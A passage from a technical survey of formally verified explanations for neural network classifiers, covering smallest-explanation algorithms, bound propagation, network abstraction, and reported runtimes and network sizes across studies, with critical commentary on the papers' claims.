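The same manuscript proposes explaining a group of inputs at once, such as patients with similar records. The explainer averages the inputs and computes explanations for this average. Each feature in an explanation may vary within an interval around its average value, and the interval is wider for features that differ more within the group. All other features may take any value.

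On data with 10 features, finding all explanations for a group took well under 100 seconds, whether the group had three members or 20. Explaining every member separately took time proportional to the group's size. A serious drawback of the group approach is that its guarantee covers inputs close to an average patient, who may not exist. The members differed by more than the intervals allowed, so the guarantee did not hold for all of them.

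The intervals are more useful for a single input, since a measured blood pressure, for example, is never exact. Allowing the features in an AXp to vary by a chosen amount added almost nothing to the runtime. But on two of the five tables, fewer than half the inputs had any such explanation once the allowed variation reached 3% or 4% of a feature's range. An older method, which widens each interval as far as possible, took 4.6 to 34.9 seconds.

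### The hitting-set algorithm for a smallest AXp

The deletion loop stops at an AXp that may be much larger than necessary. To find a smallest one, Ignatiev and colleagues used the fact that every AXp must share a feature with every CXp. Their algorithm collects weak CXps only as it needs them:

1. Find a smallest set of features that hits every weak CXp collected so far. At the start, this is the empty set.
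2. Fix these features, free all the others and call the verifier.
3. If there is no counterexample, stop. The fixed features are a smallest AXp.
4. Otherwise, add the set of features that the counterexample changed to the collection and return to step 1.

The three-feature example takes three rounds if the verifier happens to return counterexamples with few changes.

| Round | Sets to hit | Fixed | Counterexample | New set |
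|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | nothing | (0, 1, 0) | {x₁} |
| 2 | {x₁} | x₁ | (1, 0, 1) | {x₂, x₃} |
| 3 | {x₁}, {x₂, x₃} | x₁, x₂ | none, f = 2 | – |

The result {x₁, x₂} is a smallest AXp because no single feature belongs to both {x₁} and {x₂, x₃}. Fixing only one feature therefore always leaves a counterexample possible.

If the verifier had returned (0, 0, 1) in the first round, the new set would have been {x₁, x₂, x₃}. Any one feature hits that set, so it would have narrowed the search very little. With hundreds of features, the algorithm can go through exponentially many candidates, and finding the smallest hitting set is NP-hard. The verifier calls are also harder than most in the deletion loop, because nearly all features are free from the start.

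In the 2018 experiments, which used networks with at most 20 neurons, the MILP version finished nine of the 12 tabular datasets within 1,800 seconds each, and the SMT version finished seven. The table compares an ordinary AXp with a smallest one, both computed with MILP, for four of these datasets.

| Table (features) | AXp size | Smallest AXp size | AXp: average seconds | Smallest AXp: average seconds | Smallest AXp: slowest |
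|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| voting (16) | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1.77 |
| heart-statlog (13) | 8.13 | 7.09 | 0.15 | 1.01 | 8.12 |
| cleve (13) | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 | 5.14 | 39.06 |
| hepatitis (19) | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 | 2.89 | 22.23 |

Across the nine tables, the smallest AXps were 2% to 24% shorter and took about 2 to 48 times as long to compute. Ignatiev and colleagues called their overall advantage questionable. On MNIST, an hour was not enough to compute a smallest AXp for even one image.

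### Shortest explanations of texts

Texts have far fewer features than images if each word counts as one feature. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) computes smallest AXps for networks that classify texts as positive or negative. The network receives each word as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, so a text of 100 words has many more than 100 input values, but the explainer fixes or frees all the numbers of a word together.

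La Malfa and colleagues restricted each free word to within ε of its own embedding or to the smallest box containing the embeddings of its k nearest words. They expected that most explanations would contain the entire text without such a bound. For one ten-word film review, the smallest explanation already contained every word at ε = 0.1.

The hitting-set algorithm often had trouble converging on these networks, especially when ε or k was large. La Malfa and colleagues therefore added attacks that look for counterexamples with only a few changed words. Each counterexample gives the algorithm a small set to hit and saves a verifier call. They also used a second algorithm that searches for the largest set of words that can vary together without changing the class. The remaining words form a smallest AXp.

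Marabou and another verifier, Neurify, have been used to explain fully connected and convolutional networks on texts of up to 100 words. In 2018, the largest tabular dataset for which smallest AXps were computed had 22 features. Part of this progress comes from accepting a weaker guarantee than that of the 2018 explanations, which hold for all possible values of the free features.

Their method can also penalize some words more than others or require the explanation to include particular words. For example, it can take the words that Anchors selected and add the fewest others needed for the guarantee to hold.

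### How far from the smallest?

If finding a smallest AXp takes too long, it may be enough to know how close a given AXp is to the smallest size. *Towards Formal XAI* (Bassan and Katz, 2022) bounds that size by running two searches in parallel. The current set in the deletion loop gives an upper bound, and a search for very small CXps gives a lower bound.

A feature that can change the class on its own must be in every AXp. If two features can change the class together but neither can alone, every AXp contains at least one of them. The lower bound is therefore the number of such single features plus the smallest number of features needed to include at least one from every such pair. In the three-feature example, {x₁} and the pair {x₂, x₃} each contribute one, so the bound is two, which proves that both AXps are smallest. If the deletion loop had found an AXp with seven features and the lower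 bound were five, that AXp would be at most 7/5 times as large as the smallest.

Each call in the search for small CXps frees only one or two features, so it is usually quick, but the search can require many calls because an image with 784 pixels has 306,936 pairs of pixels. Bassan and Katz also group related features into "bundles", which the explainer fixes or frees together. For example, dividing the image into patches of 4 × 4 pixels would leave 49 bundles and 1,176 pairs, and the explanation would consist of patches instead of scattered pixels.

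The deletion loop is also shorter because it no longer has to test the single features. Bassan and Katz report that their approach often ran 40% faster than existing tools on networks that classify digits and clothing.

The lower bound is useful only if small CXps exist. Small CXps are plausible when a pixel can go from black to white, and Bassan and Katz point to attacks that fool large networks by changing one pixel. They are much less likely when ε is small. The CXps that SwiftCXp found averaged 66 to 572 pixels, which suggests that single features and pairs would give a very low bound in that setting. No general method can entirely avoid loose bounds, because even approximating the smallest size is hard. Bassan and Katz measure the ratio they get, without guaranteeing a good one in advance.

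### Networks that add up separate features

Another option is to choose a network for which the smallest AXp is easy to find. A neural additive model has a small network fᵢ for each feature and adds up their outputs:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₘ(xₘ)

where β₀ is a constant. With two classes, the sign of f determines the prediction. Suppose f(v) = 2 and the class is positive. Each free feature can lower f by some maximum amount, its "drop", and these drops simply add up. As long as the drops of the free features total no more than 2, the class can't change.

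For example, if four features have drops of 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.6, freeing the first three lowers f by at most 1.7, so fixing the last feature is enough. A deletion loop that freed the feature with drop 1.6 first could then free only the one with drop 0.3, and would keep two features fixed. Freeing features in increasing order of drop always gives a smallest AXp.

Calculating a drop exactly takes a lot of computation, so *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) only narrows each one down until the features can be ordered. The verifier checks whether fᵢ can fall below the middle of its possible range, and each answer halves the range. Three calls per feature were often enough. A binary search over the ordered list then finds how many features can be free, using about log₂ m calls on the whole network.

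Each fᵢ had hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons. With 20 to 30 features, the complete networks had between 3,200 and 4,800 hidden neurons, but each call used to determine the order covered only 160 neurons and one input feature. Bassan and colleagues compared their method on 50 inputs per table with the deletion loop, which tried the least sensitive features first.

| Data (features) | ε | Smallest AXp: size | Smallest AXp: seconds | Deletion loop: size | Deletion loop: seconds |
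|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer (30) | 0.01 | 4.00 | 36 | 16.27 | 637 |
| Credit (20) | 0.5 | 3.76 | 133 | 3.82 | 408 |
| HELOC home loans (23) | 0.5 | 5.59 | 318 | 9.45 | 250 |

The method was much faster on two tabular datasets but slower on HELOC, despite the paper's general claim of shorter runtimes. The difference in explanation size on the breast-cancer data is probably exaggerated, because the deletion loop's average runtime exceeded the 600-second limit, so many of its explanations must have been unfinished.

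Users usually interpret additive models by plotting each fᵢ. Bassan and colleagues tried reading the drops off such plots, using 1,000 evenly spaced values per feature. This took five to seven seconds, but only 31% of the resulting explanations for the credit data and 25% of those for HELOC were sufficient.

### Adding interactions between features

Additive models allow this speed, but their features can't interact. For example, such a model can't learn that a high income matters only when existing debt is low. The three-feature example isn't additive, because each of its two ReLUs depends on two features.

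*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) studies models whose small networks can each take several features. The number of features per small network is the model's order. Finding a smallest AXp is Σ₂ᵖ-hard again, as it is for unrestricted networks, even if the order is bounded by a constant. The drops are no longer additive, because two small networks that share a free feature may reach their lowest outputs at different values of that feature.

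One solution is to let a shared feature take a different value in each small network. This never underestimates the total drop, so the explanation is still a valid weak AXp, but it may contain more features than necessary. On housing data with eight features, these explanations averaged 1.57 features, compared with 1.26 for a search that tried every subset in order of size.

The other solution restricts the model. Features that interact, directly or through others, form a group, and no group may exceed a fixed size. The verifier bounds the drop for every subset of a group, and a MILP solver picks the best combination. Groups don't share features, so their drops add up and the result is a true smallest AXp. The following results are for order 2 and ε = 0.1, with sizes as a share of all features. The deletion loop again starts with the least sensitive features.

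| Data (features) | Smallest AXp: size | Smallest AXp: seconds | Deletion loop: size | Deletion loop: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California housing (8) | 15.7% | 50 | 15.8% | 10 |
| Diabetes (8) | 8.8% | 69 | 9.7% | 59 |
| Heart disease (13) | 18.9% | 183 | 24.9% | 1,445 |
| German credit (20) | 31.3% | 216 | 54.8% | 1,620 |
| HELOC (22) | 21.1% | 710 | 62.3% | 3,216 |

The advantage grows with the number of features. Even so, interactions are expensive. On four of the tables, a purely additive model took between one and six seconds per explanation, and the grouped model took nine to 170 times as long. Larger groups make matters worse, because a group of s features has 2ˢ subsets. For bike-rental data with 12 features, the results were:

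| Order | Largest group allowed | Accuracy | Average seconds | Inputs explained within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 91.6% | 243 | nearly all |
| 3 | 5 | 91.8% | 914 | nearly all |
| 4 | 6 | 93.0% | 3,501 | 31.8% |

The accuracy lost by restricting the network seems modest on these tables. On housing data, the additive model reached 86.2% and a model with all pairs 88.9%. In another test, an ordinary network first learned the data, and an automatic method then picked the interactions to keep. The restricted models were 2.6 percentage points less accurate on diabetes and 3.3 on heart disease, but those gaps are only four of 154 test patients and two of 61. The tables have a few dozen features at most, so these results are weak evidence about images or text, where the meaning of a pixel or word depends on many others.

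The paper also ran the general hitting-set algorithm on the models with all pairs, using a current verifier. On the two datasets with eight features, the algorithm explained all 4,128 housing inputs, in a median of 325 seconds, but only 72 of 154 diabetes inputs. It explained 8 of 61 heart disease inputs, which have 13 features, and 23 of 200 credit inputs, which have 20. These models are far larger than those of 2018. The heart disease model has about 14,600 hidden neurons if every small network in it has the standard layers.

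The housing figures are also inconsistent. The hitting-set algorithm's explanations average 1.17 features, but those from the search through all subsets average 1.26 for the same inputs. Two exact methods should agree, so undecided verifier calls or rounding probably affected at least one of them.

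## Larger networks through approximate verification

Complete verifiers time out on image networks of even moderate size. VeriX failed in most of the image-classification cases when Kolárik and colleagues ran it on networks with 200 neurons per hidden layer and let freed pixels take any value. Explainers that scale to thousands or even hundreds of thousands of ReLUs allow verifier calls to be inconclusive.

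### What an undecided call costs

A verifier call can end without an answer because an incomplete verifier's bounds are too loose or a complete verifier runs out of time. In both cases the deletion loop keeps the feature fixed, so the guarantee stays sound but the result is only a weak AXp.

Minimality then depends on the verifier, as *FAME* points out. An explanation can be minimal for one verifier, which can't prove any further feature unnecessary, while a stronger verifier could still remove dozens. In the extreme case, an explainer whose verifier never proves anything would keep every feature, and the full set of features is a valid weak AXp for a network of any size. To judge a claim about a large network, we also need to know how many features the explainer freed and how many of the others it showed to matter.

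### Bounding an output with linear functions

Most of these explainers rely on linear bound propagation. The best-known version is CROWN, which is mathematically equivalent to the DeepPoly method that VeriX used for its largest networks. The interval method computes ranges forward from the inputs to the output. *Verified SHAP* (2026) describes linear bound propagation as working backwards from the output to find two linear functions of the inputs, one a lower bound on the output and the other an upper bound.

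Take the network

g(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 1) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

with both features in [0, 1], the input v = (1, 1), and a positive class whenever g exceeds 0. The first ReLU is always on. The second can be on or off, because its sum ranges from −1 to 1. Intervals put the first output between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so they show only that g is at least 0. That isn't enough to prove that the class stays positive.

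CROWN replaces the second ReLU with a straight line that lies on or above it over the whole range. The line through the end points (−1, 0) and (1, 1) does this, so ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2. Putting this into the formula for g gives

g(x) ≥ (x₁ + 1) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = 0.5 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = x₂ = 0, where it equals 0.5. This proves without case splits that g is always positive, so both features can be free. Intervals fail here because they combine the lowest value of the first ReLU, at x₁ = 0, with the highest value of the second, at x₁ = 1. The linear bound avoids this by using the same x₁ in both places.

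The true minimum of g is 1, so the linear bound is still 0.5 too low. If the constant in the first ReLU were 0.4 instead of 1, the true minimum would be 0.4, but the same calculation would give −0.1. The verifier would then return "don't know" even though the prediction is safe.

The error depends on the range of the sum. For a range from −1 to 1, the line is up to 0.5 above the ReLU, and for a range from −0.1 to 0.1, it is at most 0.05 above. A small ε therefore settles some ReLUs completely and reduces the error for the others. In deep networks, the errors build up from layer to layer.

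*The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) gives an idea of how fast this happens, with results for two residual networks, in which some connections skip layers, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Both networks learned from images altered to fool them (adversarial training). In these tests, every pixel may change by up to ε.

| Network | ReLUs | ε | Images still classified correctly under attack | Images that CROWN proves safe |
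|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-2B | 6,244 | 1/255 | 62.24% | 57.16% |
| ResNet-2B | 6,244 | 2/255 | 54.82% | 26.88% |
| ResNet-4B | 14,436 | 1/255 | 69.75% | 23.28% |
| ResNet-4B | 14,436 | 2/255 | 61.41% | 0.24% |

The difference between the last two columns is the share of images for which the attack found no counterexample and CROWN found no proof. This share is 5% on the smaller network at 1/255 and 61% on the larger one at 2/255. An explainer's calls to the verifier are usually easier, because some pixels stay fixed.

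### Explaining a smaller network first

Shrinking the network can make each call faster. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) merge neurons that behave alike over the allowed inputs and replace them with a range.

Suppose a neuron receives the sum 2h₁ + h₂ + h₃ from the previous layer, and that for all allowed inputs h₂ stays between 0.9 and 1 and h₃ between 0.95 and 1. The smaller network drops h₂ and h₃ and uses 2h₁ plus an unknown amount between 1.85 and 2. This works well for sigmoid neurons because their outputs level off near 0 and 1, so many of them barely change.

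The smaller network outputs a range for each class, and the original network's score always lies inside it. As with interval bounds, the prediction is safe if the range for class c lies above all the others. A set of features that suffices for the smaller network therefore suffices for the original, but the reverse doesn't hold. For each feature, the explainer proceeds as follows:

1. It builds a version with 10% of the neurons and tries to prove that the feature can be free. If this works, the feature is free in the original network too.
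2. If not, it takes an input that broke the proof and runs the original network on it. If the class really changes, the feature stays fixed.
3. If the class doesn't change, the smaller network was too coarse. The explainer restores another 10% of the neurons and tries again, if necessary up to the full network.

Calls get harder as more features become free, so the explainer starts each new feature at the network size that worked last time.

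Bassan and colleagues prove that this gives the same AXp as the plain deletion loop, provided the verifier can settle every call on the full network. Their verifier, CORA, may overestimate the set of possible outputs, and two of their three networks use sigmoids, which don't split into a finite number of linear cases. Some pixels therefore probably stayed undecided even on the full network, so it is safer to treat the published explanations as weak AXps.

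The MNIST network is fully connected, with 200 sigmoid neurons per layer. Bassan and colleagues list seven such layers, but the competition that supplied the network describes six. It therefore has either 1,400 or 1,200 neurons. The CIFAR-10 network has two convolutional layers and two dense layers of 128 and 64 neurons, all with ReLUs. The traffic-sign network has two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 128 neurons, all with sigmoids, and classifies 43 types of sign with 84.8% accuracy.

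The table compares the method with the plain loop on the full network. Both use the same verifier. The sizes are the average number of pixels still fixed when the time limit expired, and the last two columns give average times without that limit.

| Data (pixels) | ε | Time limit (s) | Size, plain loop | Size, with merging | Full run, plain loop (s) | Full run, with merging (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
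| MNIST (784) | 0.01 | 100 | 409 | 204 | 208 | 122 |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024) | 0.001 | 1,000 | 449 | 308 | 1,838 | 1,181 |
| Traffic signs (1,024) | 0.01 | 10,000 | 502 | 231 | 23,504 | 10,235 |

The explanations are smaller because the method is faster. The plain loop had tested fewer pixels when time ran out, and with enough time both methods should reach the same explanation. The lasting gain is the 36% to 56% reduction in time, though explaining one traffic sign still took almost three hours.

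Switching between network sizes works better than choosing one in advance. On MNIST, using only the version with 10% of the neurons left 507 pixels fixed after 100 seconds, because it was too coarse to prove much. The 50% version left 286, and the 90% version left 373 because it was slow. Switching helped most on traffic signs, probably because network size has the largest effect on call time there. An average call took 1.9 seconds with 10% of the neurons and 15.7 seconds with 90%, compared with 0.08 and 0.25 seconds on MNIST.

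Bassan and colleagues also explained three CIFAR-10 networks of the same design, again from the competition. The networks had 2,568, 4,944 and 10,528 ReLUs, and an explanation took 335, 781 and 1,383 seconds respectively. The largest network had about four times as many ReLUs as the smallest and took about four times as long to explain. The plain loop's time also grew about fourfold, whereas the time for a complete search can grow exponentially.

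In the CIFAR-10 tests, Bassan and colleagues allowed changes of only ε = 0.001 because their network was not very robust. An ordinary digital image stores brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004, so the guarantee covers only changes too small to store in such an image. On MNIST, where ε = 0.01 allows changes of up to two steps, the results depended heavily on ε. Raising it from 0.007 to 0.012 increased the average explanation from 59 to 219 pixels and doubled the computation time.

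The method also took 36 seconds on the convolutional aircraft-taxiing architecture, compared with 8,815 seconds for VeriX. Merging neurons cut the time by only about half in the other tests, so most of this difference must come from the verifier, the hardware or the choice of ε.

### Freeing many pixels with one bound

Merging still leaves at least one call per feature. A linear bound can settle many features at once, because it is a sum with one term for each feature. The bound in the small example, 0.5 + 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, equals 1.5 at v = (1, 1). Freeing either feature lowers it by at most 0.5, so freeing both lowers it by at most 1. This is less than 1.5, so both can be free. Neural additive models also allow drops to be added this way, but those are drops in the network's own output rather than in a bound that may be loose.

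Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues build *FAME* on this idea. For every rival class i, CROWN provides a linear upper bound on how far the rival's score can exceed that of class c. At v this bound should be negative, and its distance from zero is the rival's budget Bᵢ. Freeing feature j can raise the bound by at most some cost cᵢⱼ. A whole set A of features can be free if

Σⱼ∈A cᵢⱼ ≤ Bᵢ for every rival i

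With a single rival, freeing the features that use the least of its budget first gives the largest such set. With several rivals, finding the largest set is NP-hard, so FAME greedily picks the feature whose largest share of any rival's budget is smallest.

Suppose two rivals have budgets of 10 and 20, and freeing each of three pixels would use (2, 8), (7, 4) and (3, 3) of them. The largest shares of either budget that the pixels would use are 40%, 70% and 30%, respectively. FAME frees the third pixel first and then the first, which together use 5 of the 10 and 11 of the 20. Freeing the second pixel as well would bring the first total to 12, so it stays fixed. In the tests, this rule freed almost as many pixels as an exact MILP solution.

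The bound is valid only for the range of inputs over which CROWN computed it. If all pixels can vary at once, the bound on a deep network is so loose that the budgets may be negative, and then FAME can't free anything. Earlier explainers avoided this by letting only a few pixels vary, but they had to choose those pixels in advance using a traversal order.

FAME instead allows any pixels to vary, but no more than m at once. It computes the bounds for each possible m and frees the largest batch that fits both the budgets and this limit. It then recomputes the bounds with the freed pixels and at most m others varying, and repeats until it can't free another batch. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels individually with CROWN. A second, optional phase passes the result to VeriX+ and its complete verifier to remove any pixels that CROWN couldn't settle.

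Boumazouza and colleagues mainly test on the VeriX+ networks for MNIST and traffic signs, which they describe as medium- to large-scale, though each has 20 ReLUs. The table gives the average size of an explanation in pixels and the average time in seconds to compute it on a laptop-class processor, with ε = 0.05 for MNIST and 0.01 for traffic signs.

| Network | VeriX+: pixels | VeriX+: seconds | FAME with CROWN only: pixels | FAME with CROWN only: seconds | FAME, then VeriX+: pixels | FAME, then VeriX+: seconds |
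|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 280 | 13.9 | 225 | 8.8 | 224 | 13.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 160 | 56.7 | 122 | 5.6 | 114 | 33.8 |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 | 56.2 | 333 | 5.3 | 333 | 9.3 |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 | 185.0 | 322 | 7.4 | 322 | 138.1 |

The complete verifier removed fewer than nine pixels on average from the explanations CROWN left, so the undecided calls made little difference on these small networks. FAME was much faster than VeriX+ on three of the four networks. Its explanations were smaller on all but the fully connected traffic-sign network, although the paper claims consistent gains.

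The main test of scale used ResNet-2B, the residual network with 6,244 ReLUs from the table of CROWN results, with ε = 2/255 and a data-centre GPU. VeriX+ with its complete verifier consistently ran out of time or memory, while FAME finished on every image. One round of batch freeing released only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average. Repeating the rounds with tighter bounds raised this to 476 pixels and took about 32 minutes per image.

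Boumazouza and colleagues report an average of only 241 freed pixels for the full pipeline, which adds the individual tests at the end. This average and the earlier 476 can't be comparable figures for the same images, because the added tests can free more pixels but never fix one again. They describe 241 as the average "across the full dataset", so it may include images on which FAME freed nothing, while 476 may exclude them. An explanation keeps about 548 of the 1,024 pixels if 476 is right, or about 783 if 241 is right. The 32 minutes are for the configuration that freed 476 pixels.

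Boumazouza and colleagues call FAME the first method to scale to large networks while reducing the size of explanations, but VeriX had already used DeepPoly to explain a network with 17 times as many ReLUs. FAME's narrower advance is that it handles a residual network and, by repeatedly tightening its bound, frees hundreds of pixels instead of almost none. Nobody knows how far the ResNet explanations are from minimal, because the complete verifier that could check this didn't finish.

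### Keeping undecided pixels free

On a large network, a verifier can prove that sufficiently small changes are harmless, and an attack can find counterexamples for sufficiently large ones, but neither succeeds in a wide range in between. The standard deletion loop fixes every undecided pixel again, so the set of free pixels stops growing when proofs become too hard and never gets large enough for an attack to find a counterexample.

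*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, which introduced the FaVeX search algorithm, proposes a different kind of explanation for this situation, called "verifier-optimal", that leaves an undecided feature free in all later verifier calls. Each feature ends up free, undecided, or confirmed. A feature is confirmed if the verifier found a counterexample when it freed that feature along with the free and undecided ones.

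De Palma and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small network for breast-cancer data, with nine features and ε = 0.6.

| Feature | Standard loop | Verifier-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ to x₅ | proof, free | proof, free |
| x₆ | counterexample, fixed | counterexample, confirmed |
| x₇ | timeout, fixed | timeout, undecided |
| x₈ | proof, free | counterexample, confirmed |
| x₉ | timeout, fixed | counterexample, confirmed |

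The standard explanation is {x₆, x₇, x₉}, and the reader can't tell which of these features matter. The new one is {x₆, x₇, x₈, x₉}, and only x₇ is undecided. Fixing the confirmed and undecided features guarantees the prediction, so the result is a weak AXp. If the verifier resolves every call, no feature is undecided and the result is an ordinary AXp.

A confirmed feature isn't necessarily part of an AXp, though. It is a feature that the explainer can't free in addition to all the free and undecided ones. In the standard loop, the verifier proved that x₈ can be free as long as x₇ is fixed. The new method confirms x₈ because it lets x₇ vary as well, so both results are correct.

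The new method also frees very few features after the first one the verifier cannot decide. Any later proof would have to cover that feature too, so it would also settle the query the verifier had just failed to decide.

### FaVeX on 230,000 ReLUs

De Palma and colleagues tested both definitions on two convolutional designs. The smaller has three layers, about 24,600 ReLUs and 218,000 parameters. The larger has seven layers, about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters. These counts are for CIFAR-10; the MNIST versions should have somewhat fewer ReLUs because the images are smaller. The verifier combined CROWN-style bounds with case splits on a GPU, with a 60-second limit per call.

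| Network and data | ε | Definition | Pixels kept | Confirmed | Undecided | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, MNIST | 0.25 | standard | 248 | 0 | 248 | 45 |
| | | verifier-optimal | 255 | 160 | 94 | 10 |
| 3 layers, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 461 | 0 | 461 | 150 |
| | | verifier-optimal | 462 | 210 | 252 | 19 |
| 7 layers, MNIST | 0.25 | standard | 452 | 0 | 452 | 239 |
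| | | verifier-optimal | 457 | 207 | 249 | 74 |
| 7 layers, CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | standard | 731 | 0 | 731 | 425 |
| | | verifier-optimal | 733 | 467 | 266 | 109 |

On the larger networks, the standard loop ran for about four hours per MNIST image and seven per CIFAR-10 image without showing that any pixel was necessary. Under the new definition, hundreds of pixels were confirmed in about a quarter to a third of the time, and the explanations were less than 3% larger. The new definition is faster because a call ends early when it finds a counterexample, while an undecided call runs until its time limit.

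The standard loop may have failed partly because the verifier stopped too early. Dividing the total times by the number of undecided pixels gives an average of at most 11 to 35 seconds per pixel, well below the 60-second limit. Some calls must therefore have ended undecided for a reason other than the time limit, and a verifier that ran longer might have decided a few of them.

The number of confirmed pixels is also a poor measure of quality on its own. When De Palma and colleagues switched to VeriX's traversal order for the larger CIFAR-10 network, FaVeX confirmed 729 pixels instead of 467, but the explanation kept 945 of the 1,024 pixels. The count depends on the strength of the attack as well. On the larger MNIST network, adding FaVeX's narrow counterexample search raised the count from 151 to 196.

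On one handwritten digit, the confirmed pixels formed a pattern showing how the digit could turn into another. For a human reader, this is a clear improvement over the standard explanation, which covered much of the image. The averages are less encouraging. On the larger MNIST network, 327 pixels were free, 207 were confirmed and 249, nearly a third of the image, were undecided. On CIFAR-10, an explanation kept 72% of the pixels on average.

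De Palma and colleagues conclude that formal explanations are now practical on networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs. The claim is correct about network size, but the figures for the larger networks are averages over only three images each. None of the explanations in the table comes with a proof of minimality, whereas almost all of those FaVeX found with only 100 ReLUs were minimal.

The networks were also unusually easy to verify for their size because they had undergone certified training, which adjusts a network so that a verifier can prove its predictions stable for changes up to a chosen radius. That radius was 0.2 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. The explanations used a larger ε, 0.25 on MNIST and four to eight times the training radius on CIFAR-10. Within the training radius, the verifier could probably have freed every pixel of many images, leaving no pixels in the explanation.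 Proofs are much harder beyond that radius, which helps explain the many undecided pixels.

Far more of the image would probably remain undecided at the same ε for an ordinary network with 230,000 ReLUs. ResNet-4B has about a sixteenth as many ReLUs and was trained adversarially, which makes a network more robust but not necessarily easier to verify. When all pixels could vary, CROWN proved almost none of ResNet-4B's predictions safe at 2/255, an eighth of the ε that De Palma and colleagues used for their larger CIFAR-10 network.

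## The reported sizes and runtimes compared

Explainers have handled networks of 20 to 230,000 ReLUs, and a single explanation has taken from a fraction of a second to seven hours. The table lists typical results, usually for the largest network in each study. Rows are grouped by guarantee, because a runtime means little unless we know what the explainer proved. "Sound only" covers weak AXps and regions without a proof of minimality.

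| Study | Solver | ReLUs | Parameters | Features | ε | Seconds per explanation | Inputs averaged | Hardware | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues, 2018 (hepatitis table) | CPLEX | up to 20 | – | 19 | none | 2.9 | all rows | laptop | smallest |
| Bassan and colleagues, 2026 (additive model) | – | 3,680 neurons | 147,000 | 23 | 0.5 | 318 | 50 | – | smallest |
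| Ignatiev and colleagues, 2018 (digits) | CPLEX | 15 or 20 | up to 15,700 | 784 | none | 53 | – | laptop | subset-minimal |
| Wu and colleagues, 2022 (VeriX) | Marabou | 60 | 24,790 | 784 | 0.03 | 616 | – | desktop CPU | subset-minimal |
| Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023 | Marabou | 300 | 13,305 | 5 | 0.1 | 494 (median) | 135 | two CPU cores | subset-minimal unless a call timed out |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 (VeriX+) | Marabou | 20 | 30,950 | 1,024 | 0.01 | 150 | up to 100 | desktop CPU | subset-minimal |
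| De Palma and colleagues, 2025 (FaVeX) | OVAL | 100 | 157,000 | 1,024 | 0.1 | 30 | 100 | one GPU, six cores | subset-minimal in nearly all cases |
| Gomes and colleagues, 2026 | MILP with intervals | 48 | 6,700 | 784 | none | 126 | 20 | laptop | subset-minimal |
| Izza and colleagues, 2024 | MN-BaB | 95,000 neurons | – | 1,024 | – | 4,449 | 25 | 60 CPU cores | minimality uncertain |
| Wu and colleagues, 2022 (digits) | DeepPoly | 50,960 | 312,000 | 784 | 0.03 | 1,841 | – | CPU cluster | sound only |
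| Wu and colleagues, 2022 (traffic signs) | DeepPoly | 106,416 | – | 1,024 | 0.03 | 8,770 | – | CPU cluster | sound only |
| Labbaf and colleagues, 2025 | SMT | 200 | 159,000 | 784 | none | 9 to 11 | – | – | sound only |
| Bassan and colleagues, 2025 | CORA | 10,528 | – | 1,024 | 0.001 | 1,383 | – | – | sound only |
| De Palma and colleagues, 2025 (FaVeX) | OVAL | 230,000 | 17.2 million | 1,024 | 0.063 | 6,533 | 3 | one GPU, six cores | sound only |
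| Boumazouza and colleagues, 2026 (FAME) | CROWN | 6,244 | 110,000 | 1,024 | 0.008 | 1,935 | up to 100 | data-centre GPU | sound only |

A dash marks a missing figure. De Palma and colleagues report the parameter counts of their networks. The other counts are sums over the layer sizes, and the one for FAME's residual network assumes the usual 3 × 3 convolutions.

### Why parameter counts mislead

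People usually state the size of a neural network as its number of parameters, the weights and constants that training adjusts. This count is a poor measure for formal explanation. For example, the fully connected traffic-sign network in the VeriX+ tests has two hidden layers of 10 ReLUs and ten classes. Its input is a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 values.

- First hidden layer: 3,072 × 10 weights + 10 constants = 30,730
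- Second hidden layer: 10 × 10 weights + 10 constants = 110
- Output layer: 10 × 10 weights + 10 constants = 110

The network has 30,950 parameters in total but only 20 ReLUs. More than 99% of the parameters are in the first layer, whose size depends on the image size. The same design has only 8,070 parameters for a 784-pixel MNIST digit. In both cases, there are at most 2²⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs for the solver to check.

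De Palma and colleagues state that the difficulty of verification depends mainly on the number of activations that behave nonlinearly. Two of their networks show that the number of parameters is a poor guide to the number of activations. The fully connected network with 100 ReLUs has 157,000 parameters. Their smaller convolutional network has 218,000 parameters, 39% more, but about 246 times as many ReLUs. A convolution applies the same few weights at every position in the image, so it produces many neurons from few parameters.

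*FAME* and the appendix by Wu and colleagues both list the two convolutional layers of the convolutional networks in the VeriX+ tests without an activation function. This is probably not an oversight, since the earlier VeriX paper also lists small convolutional layers without one but gives ReLUs for the convolutions in its two largest networks.

Consecutive layers with no activation between them amount to a single linear step. The convolutional traffic-sign network therefore computes the same function as a network with one hidden layer of 20 ReLUs. It has about 4,400 parameters as published, but would have 61,670 if written as one fully connected hidden layer. The ReLUs and the explanations are the same in both forms, so even a fourteenfold difference in parameter count can be meaningless.

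The network that Ignatiev and colleagues explained in 2018 also has one hidden layer of 20 neurons. Wu and colleagues describe their convolutional traffic-sign network as much more complicated than this network. It has ten classes instead of two and takes larger inputs, but has no more ReLU cases.

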